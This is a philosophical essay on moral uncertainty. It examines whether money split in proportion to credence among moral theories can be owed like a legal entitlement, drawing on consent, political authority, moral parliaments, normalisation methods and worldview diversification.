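David Estlund's more ambitious theory of normative consent concerns authority, which Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, explains as the power to create duties by issuing commands. Everyone accepts that consent to authority can be void, for instance when given under threat. Estlund asks why a refusal can't be void too. Suppose a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant who knows what to do tells an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. If it would be wrong for him to refuse to consent to her authority, Estlund thinks his refusal has no effect, and he must obey as if he had agreed. He must also obey if she never gives him the chance to agree, since refusing wouldn't have released him from the duty.

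This is the only one of these defences that aims to make hypothetical consent binding by itself. But it has to show that people have a duty to consent, and the reasons for that duty may be enough on their own to explain the authority. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection because its imagined conditions are already moral ones. Estlund can reply that a reason may rest on deeper reasons and still be part of the explanation. Edmundson is also unpersuaded, because he thinks theories of this kind have too few of consent's ordinary virtues to establish political obligation.

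Extending the idea from commands to property is harder still. Perhaps Ana ought to give Ben 10 units out of gratitude for a past kindness. If she refuses, she behaves badly, but the 10 units don't become his. Normative consent could bind her to a division if an authority had ordered it and she had a duty to accept that authority, but a division doesn't count as accepted just because she ought to accept it.

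### When there is no will to consult

Now suppose Cora models T1 and T2 as theory-agents who agree on a proportional split of her 100 units. On Tuesday, her credence in T1 falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The table shows what each pair has agreed to, or would agree to if asked that day.

| | Monday, credence 0.6 | Tuesday, credence 0.3 | Wednesday, after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben sign on Monday | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
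| Ana and Ben would have signed | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 0 |
| T1 and T2 as theory-agents | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 | No court rules on theories |

Only the signed settlement stays the same. If binding force is all that matters, the theory-agents' agreement is no worse than that of two people who never signed, since neither agreement is binding. This might suggest that the modelled agreement is just a slightly more fanciful kind of hypothetical consent. The parties in the original position are imaginary too, and because they don't know their own tastes and talents, they are hardly more like Ana than a theory-agent is.

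But there is a fact about what Ana would have done on Monday. It depends on her dislike of risk, her feelings about Ben and how badly she needs the money. Ben could be wrong about it, and Ana's friends could correct him. Someone could also have asked her, which isn't possible with a theory like T1. A theory ranks Cora's options, but the ranking doesn't settle how its agent would bargain.

Suppose Cora's model allows two deals that both theory-agents prefer to the proportional split. The first adds 30 to the value of the outcome according to T1 and 10 according to T2, and the second adds 15 and 18. John Nash's bargaining rule selects the deal with the largest product of gains, which is the first, since 30 × 10 = 300 and 15 × 18 = 270. A rule that maximizes the smaller gain selects the second, if the two scales are comparable at all. Ana and Ben might haggle over two such deals and settle on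 one. But Cora has to choose the rule for the theory-agents, and no further fact about T1 or T2 could show that she had misjudged what the agents would accept.

Hypothetical consent may not require someone who can be asked. A patient in a permanent coma will never answer, but her earlier attitudes are evidence of what she would say. Parents also agree to operations for a newborn, who has no attitudes to surgery, and what the child "would want" then mostly means what is in her interests. These cases seem to range from a person's will, through evidence of it, to interests alone. A theory such as T1 falls outside this range because it has no interests, and it loses nothing if Cora ignores its agent.

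Waldron distinguishes two uses of consent, which both Stark and Enoch discuss: an appeal to consent may be about a person's will or about the reasons she has. The theory-agents' agreement isn't about anyone's will, so it isn't a weaker version of Ana's hypothetical signature. Ana had a power that she could have used and didn't, whereas T1 never had one.

The model may be at least as good a guide to reasons as Rawls's. Enoch observes that someone can treat what Jesus would do as evidence of what is right without believing that his doing it would make it right. Cora can likewise use theory-agents to find options that look good according to both T1 and T2 and that she might otherwise have missed. But she can't use Stark's argument to show that the agreement itself makes a division just. That argument starts from people of equal standing, each of whom must have a reason to accept the outcome.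 T1 is not one of those people, so the case for the model has to depend on how good its guidance is.

### Cora's own consent

One might object that Cora's own will is present in her case. She is a competent adult who knows how the model works and has freely decided to follow it. If Ana and Ben can bind themselves to an arbitrator's decision by appointing him, perhaps Cora can do the same by appointing the theory-agents.

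An arbitrator's decision binds Ana because she agreed with Ben to accept it, so Ben has a claim that she comply. He could also release her. When Cora adopts the model, nobody else is a party. She doesn't need permission to spend her own money, and neither T1 nor its agent can receive a promise or release her from one. What she has done is make a decision, which she can reverse. (Whether she could make a binding promise to herself is a separate question, but the promise would then be to Cora, not to T1.)

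Cora could bind herself by making an agreement with someone else. If she and Ana pool their money on the condition that both follow the model, Ana has a claim on Cora to follow it, and Cora wrongs her by quietly spending everything on T2. Health care gets its 60 units because of what Cora owes Ana, and if Ana releases her, T1 has no claim to those units.

Enoch's concern for non-alienation also gives Cora's attitude some weight. Suppose one of her deepest commitments is to act on every theory she takes seriously, and she falls into a coma on Monday. Whoever manages her fund then has a reason to divide it 60/40, even if he thinks T1 is nonsense. If he spends it all on his own favourite theory, he wrongs Cora. If she wakes and tells him she has changed her mind about T1, he should follow her new instructions.

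## Legitimate procedures and decisions that bind dissenters

Ana never consented to most of the decisions that affect her share. Suppose her country's legislature votes to tax trust income at 10% to pay for flood defences. Ana considers the tax unjust and campaigned against it, but her side lost. Most people think she must still pay 3 of her 30 units. If the trustee had kept the same 3 units and spent them on the same flood defences, Ana could demand them back. Unlike the trustee, the legislature has legitimacy, the standing to make decisions that bind even those who think them mistaken. If a vote can bind Ana against her own judgement, perhaps a vote among moral theories can bind Cora after she changes her mind.

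### Legitimacy, justice and consent

The sociologist Max Weber called a government legitimate if its subjects believe in its authority. Philosophers usually mean that it has the standing it claims, whatever its subjects believe. Legitimacy also differs from justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Rawls thought that legitimate institutions can be unjust but that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit rejects the second claim. He thinks a state's justice depends on the social order it imposes and its legitimacy on how it imposes that order. An invader who introduced perfectly just taxes could therefore still lack the standing to collect them.

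Legitimacy is also different from consent, although Locke thought it required consent. Critics object that this lets people escape the laws of a just state for perverse reasons, or because they want the benefits without the burdens. Ana could avoid the flood tax by withholding her consent and still have her house protected. Locke didn't think consent was enough either, because it could never empower a government to enslave its subjects or deliberately impoverish them.

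### Reasons that don't depend on content

If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers have a duty to obey it, and they would have had a duty to obey a limit of 50 if the legislature had chosen that instead. Philosophers call the reasons for such duties content-independent because they come from a directive's source, not its merits. Ana owes 3 units because the legislature chose 10%, and she would have owed 1.5 if it had chosen 5%.

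The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought nobody should accept reasons of this kind. He argued that a rational person must always act on her own assessment of right and wrong, so she can't do something just because an authority told her to. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz also asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's.

Raz thinks authoritative directives are also pre-emptive, meaning that they replace some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager who assigns an employee a task. She should no longer act on her opinion that another task would be more efficient. But his authority may not extend to dangerous or immoral tasks, so she can still refuse those. Similarly, Ana can go on calling the tax unjust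 and campaigning for its repeal, but she can't treat her low opinion of it as a reason to keep the 3 units.

### Why the outvoted should comply

Raz's own explanation uses the service conception of authority. An authority normally has power over someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Ana already has reason to help protect her neighbours from floods, but she doesn't know how much to give or whether others will give too. The legislature can coordinate everyone's contributions. On this view, authority varies by person and subject, so a hydrologist might have less reason than Ana to defer about where the flood walls should go. Raz also allows that in some matters, such as choosing one's friends, deciding for oneself can be more important than deciding well.

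Thomas Christiano objects to Raz's condition for authority with a case adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he rightly believes that he would do the job worse than any other candidate. He will slow production most by following their orders, so the Nazis seem to meet Raz's condition for authority over him. One reply is that authority can exist only within a minimally just system, but this adds a condition that doesn't follow from the idea that authority serves its subjects.

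Christiano and Waldron base democratic authority on the equal standing of citizens. Ana and her neighbours disagree about justice but have to live under the same tax law, so one person can get her way entirely only if others don't get theirs. A vote in which everyone has an equal say is a fair way to decide. If Ana then refuses to pay, she claims a right to decide that overrides everyone else's. Waldron appeals to respect for people's opinions, while Christiano thinks this respect rests on equal concern for their interests.

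Ana might ask why equal respect should take precedence over the principle of justice that the tax violates. Christiano answers that people have an interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. They can see this in an equal vote, even when they disagree about whether a tax treats them equally. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall doubt that visibility matters as much as he claims. Even if Christiano is right, his argument has a limit, because a majority that took away Ana's vote would undermine the equality that gave its decisions authority.

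David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is fair too. If fairness were all that mattered, it is unclear why voting would have more authority than a coin. One answer is that voters tend to be right. If three people each have a 0.6 chance of judging correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and the probability rises as more such voters join. This result is the Condorcet jury theorem. But it seems to tell the outvoted only that they were probably wrong, and Estlund thinks it doesn't adequately explain why those who still disagree should treat the decision as binding. He requires a procedure that is better than chance at finding the right answer and the best at doing so, or close to it, on grounds that every qualified point of view can accept. Ana can think that the legislature made a mistake about this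 tax and still accept that its procedure meets the standard.

### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person who is unsure about morality should imagine a parliament of moral theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, and the person then does what the parliament decides.

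If the option with the most votes won, a theory with 51 of the 100 delegates could ignore the others. Newberry and Ord therefore suppose that the delegates expect a lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the result, so everyone has a reason to bargain with it. But the option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery picking one that hardly any delegate supports.

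In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and has credence in four views. On Human Welfare, only the welfare of human beings matters. Vertebrate Welfare also includes pigs but gives negligible weight to clams, and Animal Welfare includes both. No Pork absolutely prohibits eating pork.

| Option | Views that permit it, with their delegates | Total delegates | Method that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
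| Pork pie | Human Welfare (40) | 40 | My Favourite Theory |
| Linguine with clams | Vertebrate Welfare (30), No Pork (20) | 50 | Choosing what is most likely to be permissible |
| Lentil curry | Animal Welfare (10), No Pork (20) | 30 | Moral parliament |

The curry starts with the fewest delegates in favor. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, the 10 from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry, so the delegates will probably agree on it. Newberry and Ord admit that the example doesn't contain enough detail to prove this.

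Newberry and Ord also acknowledge a problem that real parliaments share. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament takes such decisions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than another series it could have made. It could avoid this by deciding everything at once, but nobody could work out the result. They leave open when a person should convene her parliament and when it should repeal its earlier policies.

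### Can the vote bind Cora?

Suppose Cora convenes her parliament on Monday with 60 delegates for T1 and 40 for T2. The delegates agree to spend 30 units of the next instalment on health care and 20 on future generations. On Tuesday she reads the new argument, and her credence in T1 falls to 0.3. She now disagrees with Monday's decision, much as Ana disagrees with the tax.

Equal standing gives Cora no reason to comply, because the delegates are not people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) write in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that "only the agent as a whole can act", and talk of theories bargaining is a metaphor. Half of T1's delegates can disappear on Tuesday without any person losing a vote. If the delegates were citizens, the moral parliament's rules would be outrageous, because a legislature does not treat people as equals if it gives them votes according to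 how plausible it finds their opinions, or misleads them about how it counts those votes.

Estlund's account doesn't help much either. The jury theorem requires independent voters, but T1's 60 delegates are either all correct or all wrong, depending on whether T1 is true. By Cora's estimate on Monday, a party-line vote for T1 has a 0.6 chance of following the true theory, and that chance would be the same with 6,000 delegates for T1 and 4,000 for T2. There are also no rival points of view to which she must justify the procedure. If she trusts the procedure because it is good at finding the right answer, she has reason to run it again on Tuesday with her new evidence.

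The service conception is more promising, since it doesn't require the delegates to be people. Cora might make better choices by following the vote than by acting on her judgement in the moment. Imagining a committed defender of T2 could remind her of considerations she would otherwise neglect. Newberry and Ord find it plausible that people who try to abide by their moral parliaments would come closer to the ideal choice than people who try to calculate expected choiceworthiness, even if the calculation is a better account of what makes a choice right. Raz's condition requires this kind of claim, but for now it is only a conjecture.

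Even if the conjecture is true, it may not support Monday's decision. Suppose Cora often reads philosophy late at night and finds the arguments much less convincing in the morning. Then she will do better to keep Monday's allocation than to move 15 units at midnight. But if the argument is good and she has understood it, Monday's delegates voted without a relevant consideration, and she should reconvene them with 30 for T1 and 70 for T2. The service conception can give her a reason to use the parliament regularly without giving her a reason to keep a result that is now less reliable than a new vote would be.

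Sometimes a new vote would make no difference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe three options that score 1, 0.7 and 0 on one theory and 0, 0.7 and 1 on the other. They use a version of Nash's bargaining rule that raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. If a failure to agree counts as 0 on both theories, the middle option wins whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Cora could therefore choose it on both Monday and Tuesday. But on Tuesday she would be choosing it for its merits, and would have done so even if she had held no vote on Monday.

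It is also doubtful that the service conception describes authority here. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore them, but he isn't accountable to her if he does. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to obey an authority without owing that duty to the authority. The parliament has no authority over Cora if Darwall is right, however good its results. It may have some if Raz is right, but T1 still has no claim to her obedience.

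According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enoch adds that an authority must intend to give people a reason and must communicate this intention to them. An imaginary parliament has no intentions, so Cora's practice of following it is closer to a personal rule, such as never changing her donations after midnight. A rule like that may also be worth keeping.

### A foundation with a department for each worldview

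The comparison is harder when real people represent the theories. Suppose a foundation gives away 50 units a year and has a department for each of two worldviews. Emil runs the health department and Farah runs the one for future generations. The board has a credence of 0.6 in Emil's worldview and 0.4 in Farah's, so Emil has a budget of 30 units and Farah has 20. When they disagree about a joint project, they draw lots, with a 60% chance that Emil decides. The lottery has to be real, because they would soon notice if it were faked.

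If Farah loses a draw, she should go along with Emil's choice even if she thinks it wrong. She accepted a job with these rules, and the board has authority over how its staff spend its money. Equal standing doesn't explain her duty, since it would give her and Emil equal chances. Her duty also doesn't prevent the board from changing the rules. The board may have good reason to defer to its department heads, who know their fields better than it does. But if it pays Emil to argue for health care whatever he privately thinks, his vote is poor evidence that health care is the better cause.

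After reading the philosopher's argument, the board lowers its credence in Emil's worldview to 0.3 and plans to cut his budget for next year to 15 units. Emil protests that the foundation has followed this worldview for ten years and owes it more than that. The foundation does have obligations in his department, but they are to people and organisations rather than to the worldview.

| Whom the decision affects | What the foundation did | What it owes next year |
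|---|---|---|
| A clinic with a signed grant | Promised it 12 units | 12 units |
| Health department staff | Agreed to give six months' notice | 2 units in wages |
| A clinic awaiting renewal of its grant | Told it to plan on 6 units, so it hired nurses | Perhaps 3 units, so that it can give them notice |
| The health worldview | Had credence 0.6 in it | Nothing |

The second clinic reasonably relied on what it was told, as Ben did when he signed his lease, so the foundation should cover at least some of the cost, even though it never promised the full 6 units. The foundation should spend about 17 units on health next year, 2 more than a proportional split would give. It would owe the same amount even if its credence had fallen to zero. The year after, when these obligations have ended, it can cut the health budget to 15 units without wronging anyone.

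Emil would have a stronger complaint if he had taken the job only because the board promised him a budget of 30 units for three years. The board would then owe him that budget even though it no longer shared his worldview. But Emil could release the board from its promise, as Ana could release Cora from their agreement to pool their money, and the board would then owe him only the 17 units.

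## Can a moral theory be wronged or treated unfairly?

Emil complained that the foundation owed something to the health worldview. Some writers on moral uncertainty use similar language when they speak of giving theories an equal say, or of fairness agreements between worldviews. If they mean this literally, a theory can have a complaint of its own, and T1's share may be more like Ana's than it has seemed.

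### Equal say

The language comes from the problem of putting T1's and T2's scores on a common scale, which Cora must do to maximise expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years of life, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If the patient is 16, the drug is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. If she is 64, it is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism. So if we match the two scales using the value of saving a life, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and about 16.5 for the 64-year-old.

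The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. He called this "a principle of fair competition among moral theories" and compared it to counting votes equally, however strongly the voters feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance between each theory's best option and its average one.

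In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that variance normalisation is less arbitrary than the other methods. It gives each theory's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. For each theory, Cora subtracts the mean from every score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. She then weights the results by her credences and adds them up.

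Suppose she must put a whole instalment into one of eight projects. On T1, one project is far better than the rest, one is far worse, and six are in between. On T2, four are good and four are useless. T1's scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and T2's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50.

| Projects | Score on T1 | Score on T2 | T1 normalised | T2 normalised | Average with credences 0.6 and 0.4 |
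|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 20 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Three training schemes | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Three vaccine laboratories | 10 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One seed vault | 0 | 100 | −2 | 1 | −0.8 |

Cora therefore chooses the clinic. With the original scores she would have chosen a laboratory, by 46 to 12, but only because T2's scores happened to be larger numbers. Lockhart's method also selects a laboratory, by 0.7 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives T2 more influence because T2 places every project at one extreme or the other, while T1 places most in the middle.

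Lockhart's method can have terrible results. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who has credence 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism and 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying. On the utilitarian theory, the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the method covers all possible options, a single lie counts as equally bad, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She would have to tell him the truth even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

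Two arguments support the view that theories have an equal say when their scores have equal variance. The first begins with the fact that a theory has no influence on the decision if it gives every option the same score. If we treat a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, we can measure its distance from the nearest theory of this kind. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from having no influence. In the second argument, we suppose that Cora's credence in one theory rises very slightly, before we know anything about her other credences. The theories have an equal say if this improves her choice by the same amount whichever theory she now finds more plausible, as measured by that theory's own scores. With some further assumptions, this also leads to equal variance.

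Neither argument is conclusive. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors show that different assumptions support other measures of spread, and they tentatively favour variance because it does well on both approaches. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one of their collaborators writes that the search for a principled method "in a certain sense" failed. It is also unclear which options to include. The book by MacAskill and colleagues favours including only those available in the decision at hand, but the article favours including all those the person might ever face, partly because the narrower method can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A.

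A theory can also have an equal say and still receive no share of anything. In Cora's original choice between health care and future generations, the scores on T1 and T2 vary equally but in opposite directions, so variance normalisation puts all 50 units into health care. Doubling T2's scores makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling.

### What the word "fair" adds

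Cora could use this formula without thinking about fairness. Sepielli points out that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and MacAskill and colleagues accept this as an objection to using equal say to discover how theories really compare. They allow that someone might be "unfair to Kantianism" by having too little credence in it, but the remedy is to re-examine the evidence.

They think the idea is stronger when two theories can't be compared at all, because a decision method should then be neutral about which theory is true. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being and average utilitarianism by average well-being. If Cora matches their scales in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will determine nearly every real choice about population, even if she finds average utilitarianism much more plausible. If she matches them in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average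 utilitarianism will determine those choices instead. Either way, an arbitrary choice about scales has overridden her credences.

That is a good reason to want a neutral method, but this kind of neutrality isn't owed to anyone. A fair coin lands heads and tails equally often, but a bent coin doesn't wrong tails. Someone who bets on tails may have a complaint. Similarly, Cora has a reason to avoid a biased method, because it will mislead her.

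Fairness in the ordinary sense can support using the same formula to combine people's preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that they could determine what a whole group does. One might scale them down even if they really are that strong, because the others would otherwise lose too much. People can also exaggerate what they want, and according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no reasonable method of this kind is immune to lying. Ben could complain that Ana had cheated him if she exaggerated her preferences to get more than he did, but if Cora exaggerates what is at stake on T2, she deceives only herself.

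### Fairness agreements between worldviews

Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*) adopted the language of fairness for practical reasons. In 2018 it planned to divide its money into buckets, each following a different worldview, an approach known as worldview diversification. It also considered moving money between the buckets under "fairness agreements", which are deals the worldviews would have made earlier if they had been agents who knew less about the world.

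Suppose T1 and T2 start with 30 and 20 units of money, and the risk of a global catastrophe is equally likely to turn out high or low. Money spent on T2's cause does twice as much good if the risk is high. T1's agent offers to leave T2 with 34 units if the risk is high, in return for leaving it with 4 if the risk is low. T1 would have 16 units if the risk is high and 46 if it is low, an average of 31 instead of 30. The good done by T2's standards would be 68 or 4, an average of 36, compared with 40 or 20, an average of 30, without the deal. Both averages are higher with the deal, so both agents should accept it.

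If research then shows that the risk is high, the fairness agreement moves 14 units from T1 to T2. If Ana and Ben had signed such a deal, Ana would owe Ben the money. But no such deal exists between T1 and T2, and as with Dworkin's painting, the result depends on when we imagine the agreement being made. A bargain made after the research would not have moved the 14 units. Cora would have had a reason to adopt the policy before the research, since it looked better on both theories, but if she first thinks of it afterwards, it just takes 14 units from health care. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra discusses a similar bargain over the size of the universe, in which one worldview could end up trading away all its influence.

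Some advocates of diversification also say that giving worldviews money in proportion to credence respects them, and that a hedger who has done so should not move the money around like a dictator. But dictators are objectionable because they rule over people, and Open Philanthropy's funders took no power away from anybody by keeping the final decision about the buckets for themselves.

### Interests and wills

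The argument against taking any of this literally is short:

1. Only something that has interests or a will can be owed anything.
2. A moral theory has neither.
3. Nobody can wrong something to which they owe nothing.
4. So nobody can wrong a moral theory.

The first premise draws on the two main theories of what rights are for. On the interest theory, which Raz defends, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is reason enough for someone else to have a duty. On the will theory, which Hart defended, she has a right if she can choose whether to enforce or waive someone else's duty. Ana's claim on the trustee fits both theories, since the money is good for her and she can waive payment.

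The two theories differ on other cases. On the will theory, newborns and animals have no rights because they can't waive anything. The right not to be enslaved is also a problem for the will theory if nobody can waive it. The interest theory can account for these rights, but its defenders have to explain why some people who benefit from a duty have no right to it. If Ben pays a nurse to look after his mother, his mother benefits most, but the nurse made her promise to Ben. Interest theorists may answer that Ben has his own interest in people keeping their promises to him, or that his mother has a right too.

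The first premise may be too narrow, since some philosophers combine the two theories and others base rights on the status of persons instead. But a broader premise that included status wouldn't give T1 rights, because T1 is not a person. The second premise is hard to deny, since nothing goes well or badly for T1, and T1 can't release Cora from a duty or insist that she perform it.

### Corporations and adherents

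Companies seem to show that a right-holder needs no inner life, since people can owe a company money and cheat it even though it feels nothing. But a company has directors who can sue or settle on its behalf, so it has something like a will, and its owners and employees have interests that depend on how it does. A theory has no such organisation. When a foundation sets one up, as it did for Emil's department, its duties are to the staff and the grantees.

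In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to act on its behalf. A legislature could presumably do the same for T1 and appoint a guardian to demand its 15 units. That would create a legal duty, but it wouldn't show that Cora had owed T1 anything beforehand. The river is also a better candidate for legal personhood than T1, because it can be polluted or clean, and the law reflects the claims of the Whanganui people, who regard it as an ancestor.

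In law, a theory's share more closely resembles a purpose trust, which has an aim rather than a beneficiary. English courts usually refuse to uphold a private purpose trust because nobody could ask a court to enforce it. Charitable trusts are an exception, since the Attorney General can enforce them on the public's behalf. So if Cora gave 30 units to a charitable trust for health care, she could not take them back after reading the philosopher's argument. The money would be as secure as Ana's, although the trustees would owe nothing to T1.

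Perhaps a hedger who ignores a theory slights its adherents. Ana believes T1, and she may feel insulted if Cora dismisses it without listening. She may be right to complain. If Cora gives T1 little credence because she is prejudiced against the sort of people who believe it, she wrongs them by not taking them seriously as thinkers. But she owes them only a proper hearing. If Cora listens carefully and still has a credence of 0.3 in T1, Ana can't demand 15 more units for health care because her feelings are hurt.

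Splitting resources in proportion to credence is a poor way to respect a theory's adherents. Cora might invent a theory that nobody else has heard of, give it a credence of 0.4 and spend 20 units on it, while a religion with a billion followers would get half a unit if her credence in it were 0.01. A government that spends its citizens' taxes may owe them equal consideration whatever it thinks of their opinions, but then it should divide the money by how many citizens hold each view rather than by its own credences.

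### Shares for possible claimants

A better reply is that a theory's share represents people or animals who may have claims. Suppose Cora's fund of 100 units came from an egg business that kept its hens in cages. On a third theory, T3, the business wronged the hens, so she owes the surviving ones 20 units, enough to keep them in a sanctuary, and may spend the rest as she likes. She has a credence of 0.4 in T3 and 0.6 in theories on which she owes the hens nothing.

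Hens have interests, so on the interest theory they can have claims, although on the will theory they can't. If T3 is true and Cora keeps all the money, she wrongs them. This qualifies the earlier contrast with the two wills, because some of what Cora takes to be hers to spend would then be owed to the hens.

But on this reply the complaint belongs to the hens, not to T3, which can no more be wronged than T1 can. Cora owes the hens 20 units if T3 is true and nothing if it is false. A proportional split of the fund would spend 40 units as T3 recommends, which is more than she owes them in either case. A share that stands in for their claim should depend on the size of the claim as well as on Cora's credence in it, but not on how she counts theories. If two different theories, each with a credence of 0.2, both implied that she owed the hens 20 units, she would still have a credence of 0.4 in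 their claim and the same reason to pay.

How much should she pay while she is unsure? Suppose she pays *x* units, and a unit withheld from hens that are entitled to it is as bad as a unit paid when none was due. If the badness grows in proportion to the error, the expected badness is

0.4(20 − *x*) + 0.6*x* = 8 + 0.2*x*,

so she should pay nothing. If withholding a unit that is due is twice as bad, the total becomes 0.8(20 − *x*) + 0.6*x* = 16 − 0.2*x*, and she should pay the full 20. She should pay a proportional amount if the two errors are equally bad but the badness grows with the square of the error. Then she minimises

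0.4(20 − *x*)² + 0.6*x*²,

which gives *x* = 8, or 40% of the claim. A large underpayment might well be more than twice as bad as one half its size, since eight units could save the hens from the worst conditions. But these calculations compare the badness of errors across theories, which may be impossible.

So a share of this kind should depend on Cora's credence, though not necessarily in proportion, and on what she has already paid. Suppose that T3 requires her to pay the hens 10 units from each instalment, and that she pays 4 from the first. If an argument then convinces her that T3 is true, she should give them 16 units from the second instalment: the 10 due from it, plus the 6 she now believes they were still owed from the first. A rule based only on her present credence would give them 10. If her credence instead falls to 0.1, proportional payment would give them 1 unit, and she could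 not reasonably ask them to return any of the first 4.

This makes the hens' share more like the payments under the disputed wills than like T1's ordinary hedging share, where nothing is owed for the past when Cora's credence rises.

Not every share can represent claimants. T1, as described so far, is a theory about where money does the most good. In Broome's terms, even if T1 is true, it gives Cora a reason to help the patients without giving them a claim to her money. She would need credence in a further theory, perhaps one on which rich people owe aid to the poor as a matter of justice, before any of T1's share could represent a debt to the patients.

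Future people raise another difficulty. If Cora stores dangerous waste carelessly, it may injure people born a century from now, and they will have a real complaint even though nobody can identify them today. Her choice may also affect which people are born, in which case it is less clear that she has made anyone worse off. But suppose T2 recommends spending 20 units to reduce the risk of human extinction, partly so that later generations can exist. If she refuses and humanity dies out, the loss may be terrible, but it is hard to see how she could have owed existence to people who never live. So only some of the spending T2 recommends could represent claims that future people will have.

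T3's score for keeping the money should already include the badness of wronging the hens, even if wronging someone is worse than merely failing to do good. Giving the hens an extra share out of fairness, because they are possible claimants, would count the same wrong twice.

### Parts of a divided self

The theories might instead belong to different parts of Cora. She has cared about the poor since she was a student, and she has recently begun to worry about future generations. If she gives everything to one cause, she may feel she has suppressed a part of herself, and people do say they owe something to a side of themselves they have neglected.

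This may describe her feelings accurately, but both commitments are Cora's. If neglecting one of them wrongs anyone, it wrongs her. She can also have a high credence in a theory she doesn't care about. Suppose an argument she can't answer gives her a credence of 0.4 in a theory she finds repellent. No part of her wants to live by it, but a proportional split would assign it 40% of her money, the same as a lifelong conviction with equal credence. If the shares were meant for parts of her self, they would have to depend on how deeply she cares about each theory rather than on her credence in it.

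If the parts were separate enough to be wronged, it would be even stranger for a hedger to set their shares by credence. If two people shared a body, it would be wrong to treat one of them as half as important after reading an argument against her opinions.

### Splitting without fairness

Cora may have good reasons to divide her money that don't involve owing anything to theories, such as preventing a theory with enormous stakes from determining the whole decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. With a credence of one in a million, the expected badness of a lie would equal that of losing 10⁹⁴ lives. Under a proportional split, a theory with the same credence and equally large stakes would determine the use of at most 0.00005 units of Cora's 50. Still, if the stakes are comparable across theories and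 that large, limiting the theory's influence might be a mistake. Variance normalisation also reduces the influence of such theories without dividing the money, so the aim of preventing one theory from dominating doesn't by itself favour a split.

Another reason for a split is that one theory's units are hard to convert into another's. Suppose Cora has equal credence in a theory on which a chicken counts for a hundredth as much as a human being and a theory on which chickens count for nothing. If she fixes the value of a human being at 1, a chicken's expected value is 0.005, and helping huge numbers of chickens cheaply will probably look best. If she fixes the value of a chicken at 1 on the first theory, a human being is worth 100 on that theory and could be worth an astronomical amount on the second, so helping humans will look best. Open Philanthropy gave such reversals as a reason for having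 separate buckets, since each bucket can use its own units. A split is one reasonable response, but My Favourite Theory doesn't need a conversion rate either.

Diminishing returns are a more direct reason to divide money among causes. The first units spent on a cause usually go to its best opportunities, so a donor who spends everything on one cause may miss excellent chances elsewhere. Open Philanthropy considered a case in which a dollar spent on hens does as much good as 5 years of improved human life, while ordinary health charities need $500 to improve one year. Then somebody finds a treatment that could improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. At 2 years per dollar, it is a thousand times better than the usual health grant but less than half as good as helping the hens. Many people would want to fund it anyway, at least if they doubted the conversion between hens and humans.

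Returns depend on what other donors do. If nearly all the world's charitable money followed one of two worldviews that Cora found equally plausible, she might give most of hers to the other because its best projects still lacked money. This explanation is simpler than saying that she is compensating a worldview for unfair neglect. If a stranger gave 500 units to health care, she would have a reason to move money from T1 to T2 even though her credences were unchanged. But a gift of 500 units to Ana would not change the 30 that the trustee owes her.

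## How a theory's share should change when credences change

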